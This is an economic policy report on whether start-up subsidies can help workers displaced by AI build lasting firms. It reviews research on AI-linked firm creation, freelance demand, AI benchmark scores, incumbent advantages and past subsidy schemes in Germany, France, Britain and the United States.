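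The extra firms were all small, with registered capital below 1 million yuan, and more of the founders were starting their first business. The increase was largest in sectors such as retail, business services and online platforms. The number of new firms fell slightly in construction and manufacturing.

Some of these firms might otherwise have opened a few streets away, which would make the national figure too high. Cai and colleagues checked whether they were simply measuring inventive neighbourhoods, and the effect largely disappeared when they used other patents instead of AI patents. But this also means the gains came where people already understood AI, so they are weak evidence of what a laid-off clerk elsewhere could do.

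Bena and colleagues found a similar increase in the United States. They ranked industries by how often people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do the tasks involved. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose over 20% more in the more exposed half of industries than in the less exposed half. In official data on broader sectors, the gap in business applications was only 3.8%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. New firms in exposed industries also started with about 25% fewer employees. But because there were more of them, total employment in new firms still rose by 7%, not counting any jobs lost at existing firms.

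### Applications and employers

The most quoted evidence of a boom is the monthly count of American business applications. People filed nearly six million in the 12 months to March 2026, the most since the series began in 2004, according to Traders Union's *U.S. workers turn to startups*. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) suggests that AI may explain the boom, but adds that almost none of these founders plan to hire.

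An application is only a request for a tax number. Every firm that pays staff needs one, but people also apply when they form a company without employees or want a business bank account. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) therefore also estimates how many applicants will start paying employees within four quarters. The table gives the figures as first published in the bureau's releases for November 2025, March 2026, June 2026 and September 2026. Nordqvist's *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (2026) gives the October figures.

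| Month | Applications | Expected to employ someone within four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 535,041 | 31,434 | 5.9% |
| March 2026 | 491,941 | 28,980 | 5.9% |
| June 2026 | 531,423 | 29,741 | 5.6% |
| September 2026 | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

About one business application in 18, or roughly 5.6%, is likely to lead to a firm with employees, compared with an average of 10.2% since 2005, according to Finder, a comparison website. The share has fallen mainly because many more people apply, while the number of expected employers has not shrunk over the long run. That number was 22,694 in July 2004, before seasonal adjustment, according to FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026).

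Some firms take longer to hire. Counting those projected to hire within eight quarters instead of four raises the estimate to between 39,000 and 41,000 a month for the first five months of 2026, according to FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Eight Quarters* (2026). That is still less than a tenth of applications.

The U.S. Census Bureau bases these estimates on how earlier applicants behaved. Its April 2026 release had records of actual new employers only up to the end of 2023. If AI has since allowed more founders to manage without staff, the estimates are too high, and it will take a few years to find out.

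Germany's boom in founders looks similar, since almost all of the increase in 2025 was part-time.

### Do AI layoffs create one-person firms?

*AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups* (Garekar, 2026) connects new solo businesses with job cuts at technology companies, more than 100 of which cut over 115,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026. Layoffs push some people to start firms, and *The workers you let go today may be the founders you compete* (Oyedeji) describes London Business School research on this. Nokia's former engineers were more likely to start firms than similar people laid off elsewhere.

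But AI layoffs are far too few to explain the boom in applications. People filed around 500,000 a month, while Challenger counted 142,393 AI job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. If all of those workers had applied, they would account for about 2.5% of applications over that period. If one in ten had, they would account for 0.25%. The count is incomplete, but even if the true number were ten times larger and one in ten applied, they would account for only 2.5%.

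The timing does not fit either. Job cuts attributed to AI more than doubled in 2026, but the number of business applications was about the same in October 2026 as in October 2025, and the number of expected employers was about 6% lower.

Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries tended to come from companies that were adding staff, and had not taken pay cuts. They concluded that the new technology, rather than poor prospects at work, had drawn these people into business. This evidence is limited because they could match only about a third of start-ups to founders' LinkedIn profiles, and their database of innovative companies would miss most freelance designers. Their data also end in 2024, while about two-thirds of the AI-attributed job cuts since 2023 came in 2026.

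There is also some evidence linking AI to ordinary self-employment. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* reports that workers in occupations suited to AI became more likely to move into self-employment after ChatGPT's release. Some may have lost their jobs or expected to, while others may have realized that AI would let them run a business alone. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to link layoff records to business registrations, as the Finnish studies did for Nokia. For now, it seems most likely that AI layoffs are adding a modest number of solo businesses to a boom that began for other reasons.

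### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice helps owners run their businesses better, in a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

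The researchers randomly assigned owners to receive either an AI adviser or a standard business guide. The adviser, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, answered owners' questions on WhatsApp with three to five suggestions at a time. Owners given the guide barely used it. The researchers surveyed everyone about sales and profits four times over two months, and 97% answered every survey.

The latest version of the study, published in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no detectable effect on average. But among owners whose sales and profits had been in the bottom half before the trial, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. In the top half, the adviser probably improved results, perhaps by over 15%.

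The loss is better established than the gain. The 2024 version estimated an 8% loss and a 15% gain, and only the gain's margin of error included zero. The difference between the two halves was statistically significant in that version.

Weaker and stronger owners asked the adviser similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they followed different suggestions. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Those changes brought in too few extra customers to cover their cost. Stronger owners more often chose something specific to their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café owner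 who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold drinks to people waiting for their cars.

The trial took place in 2023, when 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool. Today's models are far more capable, and one that could read a firm's accounts might warn the owner against a money-losing discount. The researchers recommend giving AI more information about the business and warning users about steps that shrink their margins. Better models would not eliminate the problem, because the owner would still have to decide which advice fits.

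Most unemployed founders have no sales record that would place them in the stronger or weaker half. But many start in a hurry with weak plans, so a good number would probably choose among AI suggestions the way the weaker Kenyan owners did. A degree may not prevent this, since the typical Kenyan owner had one. Experience in the trade might help more, because someone who has spent ten years in an industry can better judge whether a suggestion will work there. This is another reason for the experience rule in the American Self-Employment Training pilot.

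Bad advice could also hurt other firms. If AI encourages subsidised founders to cut prices, displacement would probably rise.

### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper, describes a newer trial of 515 high-growth start-ups around the world. All of them received technical training and credits for AI models, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

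The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff.

This result is far better than any American training programme for unemployed founders achieved, but the participants were high-growth start-ups, a small and ambitious minority of new firms. The top tenth of them gained the most, so the typical start-up gained less than the average suggests, and a one-person consultancy might gain less still. The programme lasted ten weeks, and the published results do not cover survival. But showing founders how similar firms use AI costs little, and a public scheme could test it by offering it to founders chosen by lottery.

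The effect on jobs is less encouraging for governments that want new firms to hire. *AI-Native Firms* finds that start-ups built around AI are 25% smaller than others of the same industry and age, and that their share of entry-level workers is about 15% lower. Most of these companies had professional investors. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports that, among nearly 95,000 existing American start-ups, those most exposed to AI cut employment by about 8% after ChatGPT's launch while their output rose. Bena and colleagues cite a smaller fall of 3% from the same research.

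If subsidised firms follow this pattern, each will create fewer jobs beyond the founder's own. The surviving German firms from 2009 averaged 1.4 such jobs after 40 months, and a government should probably assume fewer for founders starting in office trades today.

There is little evidence on whether firms started with AI's help survive. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* found no change in closure rates in industries exposed to AI. But its data end in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when such firms had hardly had time to fail.

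*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and digital tools. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. But 97% of solo products received no update on the site within a year, up from 95.1% before ChatGPT. Teams increased their share of the ten highest-ranked products each day from 50% to 53%. The study followed some products for a year, but not the firms behind them.

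Most solo products had no update before ChatGPT either, and a product can keep selling without one, so the 97% is less discouraging than it sounds. Before ChatGPT, about five of every 100 solo products received an update. If twice as many people now launch products and 3% update them, that makes six. On this measure, AI has produced many more attempts and perhaps slightly more lasting products. That may be good for someone trying out an idea in the evenings, but it is a poor reason to give up unemployment benefit.

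None of these studies tests AI with people who are starting a firm because they lost a job. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), a trial registered by researchers in Chile and Belgium, comes closer to ordinary small firms. It offers a short online course on generative AI along with marketing and inventory management. The trial was due to end in October 2026, and its results are not yet available.

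### OpenWorks and other help with AI

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI announced OpenWorks, which offers small firms free help with AI. According to *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI pays local specialists up to $8,000 a month to spend four full days a month working in person with small businesses and hold one community workshop. They might help an owner find customers, run an advertising campaign or build a simple tool. The businesses also get three free months of ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's paid workplace product.

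The pilot covers 20 American communities, from New York to Fargo. It is open to independently owned businesses such as restaurants, shops and manufacturers, but not to software companies or firms with venture capital or private equity owners. A displaced programmer who starts a software firm would not qualify, but a laid-off marketing manager who opens a small agency probably would. The manager would have to open the agency first, because the pilot does not help people who are still deciding whether to start a business.

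OpenWorks is less than two weeks old and has no published results. OpenAI has not disclosed how many specialists it will pay or for how long. If each community had one specialist who saw four firms a day, the pilot would reach about 320 firms a month. OpenAI and the SBDC advice centres aim to reach at least 1,000 businesses through joint training workshops. For comparison, Americans file more than 1,000 business applications every two hours.

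The in-person format is promising because a specialist can talk an owner out of a bad AI suggestion, and the weaker Kenyan owners had nobody to do this. The start-up trial also suggests that learning where to use AI helps more than another subscription. But OpenAI gains whether or not the businesses do, since some will start paying for ChatGPT after three months. The number of firms that subscribe would therefore be a poor measure of success. If more businesses apply than the specialists can see, OpenAI could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the sales of those it chose with the sales of the rest.

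Help of this kind may also miss the people who need it most. Drawing on a national survey of American owners with fewer than ten employees, Smith (2026) argues in *The Main Street AI Paradox* that the smallest businesses may have the most to gain from AI but face the greatest constraints in making it work. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business-planning tool at a small business centre, raises a similar concern about owners with few contacts and little time to learn digital skills. Its designers tried to make the tool usable by people who had never tried generative AI, while keeping advanced features for those who had. A public scheme for displaced workers would need to serve a similar range of people, from programmers who use AI every day to customer-service staff who lost their jobs to it and have little other experience of it.

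## Does AI undercut new small firms?

A new firm's customers and competitors can use the same AI tools as its founder. Customers may use a cheap subscription to do work they would have paid a laid-off copywriter to do, which would leave the copywriter with no market. Established firms may cut their costs further than a newcomer can and then lower their prices. The newcomer would still have customers but couldn't serve them at the going price.

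### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms give the earliest evidence on lost customers, because clients there buy one job at a time and can stop whenever they like. Researchers have mostly compared trades that ChatGPT handles well with trades it handles badly, before and after its release. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, reports that Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found a 21% fall in job posts for writing and coding, relative to more manual work, within eight months of the release. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

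Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in writing-related trades had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release, according to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The average job therefore paid about 3% less. These losses are much smaller than the fall in posts, possibly because some freelancers gave up, which left more work for the rest. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Yiu and colleagues found falling demand caused some workers to leave the platform and others to bid for fewer jobs.

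*From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that Hui and colleagues found top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest, and perhaps worse. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, most sharply for short jobs. In work that complements AI, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. A displaced worker who joins a platform has no ratings, so clients may treat even someone with a twenty-year career as a novice.

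*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites studies suggesting that wider economic shocks, rather than AI, explain part of the fall in demand for exposed work. Comparing trades removes the effect of a slump that hits all of them equally, but not of one that hits programming and marketing harder than other work.

### What companies stopped buying

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked companies' spending through payments recorded by Ramp, the American expense-management firm where he works. Of the companies that bought from freelance platforms in both of the first two quarters of 2022, more than half bought nothing there in the second quarter of 2025. The platforms' share of all spending in the data fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

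Some of these companies would have stopped using freelancers anyway, since many need one only for a single project. Stevens therefore compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers with companies that had used them little. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the heaviest users spent an extra three cents on AI, and the next heaviest spent an extra 30 cents. He thinks the true figure is between 3 and 30 cents.

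Both estimates leave out the cost of the employees who now write the prompts and check the results, so they overstate the saving. The three-cent figure could mean that companies replaced freelancers very cheaply, or that they no longer needed freelancers and happened to buy a few AI subscriptions. The heaviest users had spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later fall in that spending may be a return to normal.

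The platforms' 2026 results show that demand is weakest for basic, low-priced work. At Fiverr, which is known for small, cheap jobs, active buyers fell 21.9% to 2.7 million in the year to the second quarter, and marketplace revenue fell 15.5%. CTech (2026) reports that the decline was concentrated in basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming. Fiverr then cut its forecast and now expects 2026 revenue to be 14% to 17% lower than in 2025, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). Its chief executive told investors that customers were adopting AI faster.

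At Upwork, which handles larger projects, average spending per client rose by 8% to a record $5,418, and contracts worth $100,000 or more grew by 7%. Upwork (2026) also reported in its third-quarter results that clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills, about 12% of all client spending on the platform and 55% more than a year earlier.

Both companies also attribute weak demand to people asking AI assistants questions they used to type into a search engine, so fewer of them reach the platforms. Fiverr expects this to continue into 2027 (Edgeman, 2026, *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). If search is the main cause, the results are weaker evidence about whether customers still want designers. But founders who rely on their websites to bring in clients could lose business for the same reason.

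Losing small jobs especially hurts newcomers, because a founder without references usually starts with a logo or a short brochure and uses it to win larger work.

### Which trades gained and lost

The most detailed recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both rather report that AI changes freelance work than that it destroys it. The researchers compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork, and tracked how each trade's share of job posts changed between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

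| Gained share | Percentage points | Lost share | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 | Web development | −1.98 |
| Video and animation | +1.38 | Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Software testing | +0.58 | Content writing | −0.57 |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.49 | Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| International and immigration law | +0.41 | Data entry and transcription | −0.30 |

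Content writing's share of posts fell by almost a third in a year, to 1.27%. Graphic, editorial and presentation design, one of the trades in which Goldman's economists see AI eliminating jobs, lost only 0.14 percentage points and still accounts for more than a tenth of posts.

These are shares of a total that was falling, so a trade could gain share and still lose work. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall.

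Chin and colleagues also tested whether the trades people use ChatGPT for most are the ones that lose share on Upwork. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 trades fitted this pattern. Another 14 lost share despite relatively little ChatGPT use, and six gained share despite heavy use. ChatGPT use is therefore a rough guide to which trades will lose share, but it could easily mislead a founder.

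Past results are not a safe guide either. The 2025 review reported that web developers completed more work and earned more after ChatGPT's release. By 2026, web development was losing share faster than any other trade on Upwork. The measures differ, but the most likely reason for the change is that AI went from helping developers write code to building simple websites for people who can't code. A government that made a list of safe trades would have to keep revising it.

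Upwork posts that involve AI have fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same trade and month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts work 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the extra money mostly pays for bigger projects. A displaced marketer who can use AI to deliver a whole campaign may find clients more easily than one who sells advertising copy, but is unlikely to earn a much higher hourly rate.

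### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work AI could do, whereas the freelance studies measure what customers have already done. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay, most of them through Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans, music and data charts. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was 28.9 hours and $633.

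An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects in an index built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. By the following summer the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model passed 41.3% in November 2026, or about 99 of the 240 projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

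Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. In 2025 most agents had an hour per project by default and limited software. By the summer of 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a separate AI critic that sent work back for revision. The gain is still real, since anyone can use such a set-up, but the 2025 score understated what the models could already do.

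The score does not mean that AI can do 41% of freelance jobs, let alone of jobs in general. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs a physical presence, contact with the client or a team. They also left out most legal work, for privacy reasons, and anything that takes months to judge, such as improving a site's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that each project comes with a complete brief and that the agent gets no feedback while working. Real clients often don't know what they want until they have seen two versions. Brand and Burnham conclude that even AI with very high scores would change how people do these jobs, with more delegating and checking, without replacing the professions.

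The score understates the threat in other ways. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so the index omits one of the hardest-hit trades on Upwork. The test also requires work as good as a professional's, while a café owner who needs a menu may settle for something worse that costs almost nothing. Fiverr lost a fifth of its buyers while the best agents were still failing more than four projects in five.

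Cost also affects how many customers will switch. A client who tries AI first pays for the attempt and, 59% of the time, must also pay a professional. Trying AI first saves money on average only if the attempt costs less than 41% of the professional's price, or about $83 on a $200 project. The summer tests capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. A client who spent $50 would come out ahead, while one who spent $150 would lose money on the median project but still save on the average one, at $633. Few attempts reach the cap, and prices are falling. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) it reads and $40 per million it writes, a fifth less than the previous version.

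This calculation assumes that clients can tell good work from bad, which can be hard. In one test, GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom. It made a convincing picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unusable. The researchers also tried an AI judge, which accepted two to three times as many projects as the human judges did. A founder who knows the trade could earn money checking and repairing AI output for clients who can't do it themselves. That business would shrink as the failure rate falls, and the rate fell from 82% to 59% between two versions of the same model.

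### What large incumbents have that founders lack

Even where customers still want to buy from a firm, an established firm may have the lowest costs. OpenAI concedes that established firms could capture most of the gains from AI.

Incumbents have data that new firms lack. An insurance broker with 20 years of claims on file can have AI compare a new claim with thousands of old ones, while a former claims manager who sets up alone has only general knowledge and whatever AI learned in training. Incumbents also already have customers. A large accounting firm can offer all its clients a cheaper AI-assisted service in one email, whereas a new bookkeeper has to find each client separately.

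Capital and staff matter because AI saves little until someone has reorganised the work around it. A company with 500 employees can assign five of them to that reorganisation for six months and write off the attempts that fail. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* says small firms have historically adopted technology later than large firms because of a shortage of capital, limited technical expertise and the cost of fitting new tools into existing systems. It warns that such delays can widen the gap between the two.

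Some firms also get the strongest models earlier, or versions the public can't use. Anthropic lets verified security teams and life scientists apply for capabilities that it blocks or limits in the general version of Fable 5.2. This makes no difference to most displaced office workers, since bookkeeping and design don't need restricted models. But a laid-off security analyst who wants to test companies' defences would have to be verified, and could lose work to larger firms in the meantime.

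Depending on one supplier is a more common risk. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then suspended access and later restored it, according to a notice on its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* page. A large company can keep contracts with several AI suppliers and staff who know how to switch, but someone who runs a whole business on one model may miss deadlines until access is restored.

### AI use by firm size

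Larger firms use AI more. In a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Those firms employed 32% of workers, so they were larger than average. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025 among those with 250 or more employees, but rose far less among those with fewer than 50, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

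Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, found a much wider gap between small and large employers. In 2025, 1.3% of the smallest third of employers mentioned AI in a job advert, compared with 11.1% of the largest third and 49.9% of the top 1%. But a company that posts 1,000 adverts has many more chances to mention AI than one that posts two, so these figures exaggerate the gap.

The smallest firms are an exception to the pattern. ITIF, a think tank that favours technology, reports in *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025) that 7% of American firms with one to four employees used AI in early 2025, the second-highest rate of any size class. About 10% expected to use it within six months, compared with 16% of large firms. New solo businesses belong in this group, but so do many old firms with no plan to change.

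Firms that use AI more do not necessarily gain more from it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI. In the United States 78% did, far above the Census figure, probably because the two surveys asked different questions of different firms. NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, reports that effects on employment and productivity were still small. If most large companies had cut their costs sharply, the survey would probably have shown it. But the survey ended in January 2026, when the best agents still failed more than 95% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it is a poor guide to what large firms can do with the models released since.

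The evidence on market concentration is weaker still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a small number of countries, companies and deals account for most investment in AI. This concerns the companies that build AI, not the accountants and agencies that use it. Concentration among suppliers could hurt every user by raising prices, but prices have been falling. It is still unclear whether large firms are taking sales from small ones in ordinary service trades. The American and Chinese studies of firm creation found that more firms opened where AI was most useful, which would be unlikely if incumbents were already shutting newcomers out. However, more openings can also lead to more closures later.

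### Why small firms may keep up

The main reply to these worries is that almost anyone can rent nearly the same AI as a large company. In earlier waves of technology, only big firms could buy a mainframe or build their own software. Fable 5.2 has one published price per token. Large customers may negotiate discounts, but a solo consultant's bill is small enough that a discount would hardly matter.

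Small firms may also change faster. A founder can decide to have AI draft every client report and start that afternoon, while in a large company the decision may involve the legal and IT departments and managers whose teams would shrink. The Census survey gives some support for this. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer parts of the business, so most had added it to a few tasks and left the rest unchanged. In the recent trial with 515 start-ups, those shown how to reorganise around AI earned far more than the others, which also suggests that firms mainly lack know-how rather than access to models.

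A new firm's lead in reorganising work around AI probably won't last, because large firms can copy what works or hire someone who has done it. Incumbents' advantages in data and customers last longer. A founder's best chance is to gain enough loyal clients before the large firms catch up. In a trade such as translation, where AI use is already widespread, there may be little time left to do that.

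### A subsidised founder at the new price

An invented example shows when a subsidy can help. Established firms charge €1,000 to prepare a small company's annual accounts, which costs them €800. AI then cuts their cost to €400, and competition pushes the price down to €500. Two unemployed people start firms that offer the same service. All costs include a modest living for the owner.

| | Cost per job | Profit at the old price of €1,000 | Profit at the new price of €500 |
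|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent before AI | €800 | €200 | −€300 |
| Incumbent with AI | €400 | €600 | €100 |
| Founder with low costs | €450 | €550 | €50 |
| Founder with high costs | €600 | €400 | −€100 |

Suppose each founder does eight jobs a month. The founder with costs of €600 falls €800 a month short of a living. A German founder with an average benefit would receive about €1,400 a month for six months, which covers the shortfall. The payment then drops to €300, leaving the founder €500 a month short. The firm probably closes soon afterwards, even if the founder's skill and effort have not changed.

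The founder with costs of €450 earns €400 a month more than they need to live on. Setting up the firm might cost €2,400 before the first client pays, and the extra €400 a month repays this in six months. Someone with no savings and no bank loan could not cover the setup cost without help, so in this case a few months of public money leads to a firm that lasts.

Temporary subsidies can therefore cover the cost of entering a market, but not a lasting cost disadvantage. To keep the high-cost founder in business, the state would have to pay €100 a job indefinitely for work that costs the founder €600 and others €400. The founder would also take much of that work from existing firms, as new firms took some after France's 2002 reform.

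The founder with high costs would have made a profit of €400 a job at the old price. A business plan based on last year's prices would look sound to a chamber of commerce, whose reviewer might not know that the price was about to halve. Officials who approve plans in trades exposed to AI should ask whether the firm would survive at half the current price.

Real markets are more complicated than this example. If few firms compete, the price may stay near €1,000, and both founders survive while incumbents keep the savings. If incumbents compete hard, they can charge €440 and still make money, so even the founder with costs of €450 fails. A lower price may also attract new customers, such as tiny companies that used to do their own accounts. That would help the low-cost founder find work but would not help a founder who loses money on every job.

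A founder's costs can also fall. If the €600 reflects inexperience with AI, a few months of practice and training might bring it down to €450, and a subsidy that covered those months would have been well spent. If it reflects an expensive system whose cost the incumbent spreads over 10,000 clients, practice won't help. Shared services like those OpenAI proposes could help if they let many small firms split the cost.

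### Trades that look less exposed

Physical and local work looks safest because chatbots can't do it, but the direct evidence is limited. The freelance studies cover only work that people can sell online, so even the "manual" jobs in them are weak evidence about plumbers, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work. The Census survey does show that AI use is concentrated in information, professional services and finance, and in China the surge of new firms linked to AI did not extend to construction and manufacturing. Robots are the longer-term threat. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of robot control in simulation, up from 27.6% for the previous version. But simulated tasks are much easier than real ones in a cramped cellar, and robots cost money, so a plumber starting a firm today probably has years before facing competition from robots.

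Licences protect some trades because only qualified people may sell the service. The gains for contract and immigration law on Upwork fit this, while bookkeeping, which often needs no licence, declined slightly. These changes cover one year and a small part of the legal market, and customers can still ask AI instead of a lawyer. Licences also take time to earn, so few displaced office workers could qualify as electricians or lawyers before a start-up subsidy runs out.

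Trust is harder to measure. Clients on Upwork are spending more on larger contracts, where mistakes do more damage and clients may want a person who will answer for the result. But top ratings on a freelance platform did not protect freelancers after ChatGPT arrived. Ratings from strangers probably help a founder less than a former client who knows the founder and can call when something goes wrong.

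Moving to a safer trade is also risky. Firms that former Nokia staff started outside their old field closed more often than comparable firms. A copywriter who opens a gardening business avoids the threat from AI but can no longer use most of what they learned in ten years of marketing. Founders may do better to offer the part of their old job that customers still want a person to do. A former claims manager could visit damaged houses and argue with insurers on the owners' behalf, instead of writing reports that AI now drafts for a few euros.

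## What the programmes share, and what they could do at scale

Evaluators used quite different comparison groups across the schemes, so the results below are not a ranking. "No figure" means nobody has measured the result.

| Programme | Payment | Participants compared with | Effect on employment | Deadweight | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, bridging allowance and Ich-AG, 2003 | benefit plus a social security supplement for 6 months, or up to €14,400 over 3 years | similar unemployed people | +14.5 to 22 points after about 4½ years | no figure | no figure |
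| Germany, Gründungszuschuss before the 2011 cutback | about €13,100 | similar unemployed people | +14 points (men), +19 (women) after 21 months | 49% by intention, 21% after counting help with survival | no figure |
| Germany, Gründungszuschuss since the cutback | about €10,350 | similar people who did not apply | +26 points (men), +30 (women) after 18 months | slightly higher than before | no figure |
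| France, insurance since 2002 | top-up when the firm earns less than the benefit | industries less exposed to the reform | no figure for founders; 14 points more new firms | 60% in a survey of an older scheme | 33 to 89 jobs per 100 created |
| Washington State trial | benefit, then the rest as a lump sum | applicants who lost the draw | more time in work, no clear gain in earnings | no figure | no figure |
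| Massachusetts trial | benefit without job search | applicants who lost the draw | 1.3 months longer in paid jobs | about 61% | no figure |
| Project GATE | training only | applicants who lost the draw | no lasting rise in business ownership | close to 100% after 5 years | no figure |
| Self-Employment Training pilot | up to $1,000 | applicants who lost the draw | +3 to 4 points after 18 months | about 92% | no figure |
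| Sweden | benefit for up to 6 months | similar unemployed people | 85% left the register for work, against 63%; weak in a later audit | 20% to 40% | founders' answers only |
| Britain, Enterprise Allowance | £40 a week for a year | nobody | 11 to 35 fewer unemployed per 100 entrants in the first year | 45% | about 50%, very uncertain |
| Britain, New Enterprise Allowance | up to £1,274 | nobody | no figure | 61% of those still trading | no figure |
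| Nokia, Finland | €10,000 to €25,000, plus severance | similar staff laid off elsewhere | none detectable | about 85%, imprecise | no figure |

The deadweight figures for the American trials are the control group's rate of self-employment divided by the programme group's. In Massachusetts, the rates were 28.6% and 47.2%, so about 61% of the participants who tried self-employment would probably have done so anyway. These figures leave out any help the programmes gave firms after they opened.

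The last column is nearly empty. Only the French researchers measured displacement from firms' own records, and the British estimate rests mainly on surveys of founders.

### Common results and the reasons for the differences

Participants usually do better than similar unemployed people who don't take part. The German and Swedish evaluations found this, and the American trials mostly found smaller gains. Nokia's grants are the main exception, but Nokia's staff also had the best alternatives to starting a firm.

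The subsidised firms stay small. In the countries that Caliendo reviews in *Start-up subsidies for the unemployed*, between 17% and 36% of them had hired at least one person. The average number of extra jobs per surviving firm ranged from under 0.5 in France to 1.1 in Germany.

Few people take part in these programmes. Germany's schemes drew almost 10% of the unemployed in their best year, and Britain's never covered more than about 5%. In New York and Oregon, 1% or fewer of benefit claimants applied for self-employment assistance. Even at Nokia, founders made up only about 11% of the 5,000 Finnish staff the company counted.

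Payment size explains some of the differences in results, though the German cutback suggests that money beyond about six months of living costs adds little.

What participants would otherwise have done matters at least as much. The German subsidy made the most difference to people who struggle to find jobs, while Nokia's grants changed little for engineers whom other companies wanted to hire.

Some of the gap between the German and American results probably comes from the methods. In the survey of people eligible for the reformed German subsidy, Bellmann and colleagues found that only about 5% of the comparison group were self-employed after 18 months. Yet in the older German study, about half of the founders had intended to start a firm anyway. If that many would have done so, the comparison group represents them poorly, because hardly anyone in it started a firm.

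The subsidy adds nothing for founders who count as deadweight. A measured gain of 22 points should therefore be closer to 17 if they make up 21% of participants, and about 11 if they make up 49%. This correction may be too large, because Caliendo and Tübbicke got similar estimates when they used regional differences in approval instead of matching. But it is a reason to treat the German gains as the upper end of what a new scheme could achieve.

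Bellmann and colleagues also cite a 2015 study that found deadweight rose slightly after the 2011 cutback. This weakens the case that stricter caseworkers produced the larger effects measured afterwards, and makes the slower growth of those years a more likely explanation.

### An estimate for one million displaced workers

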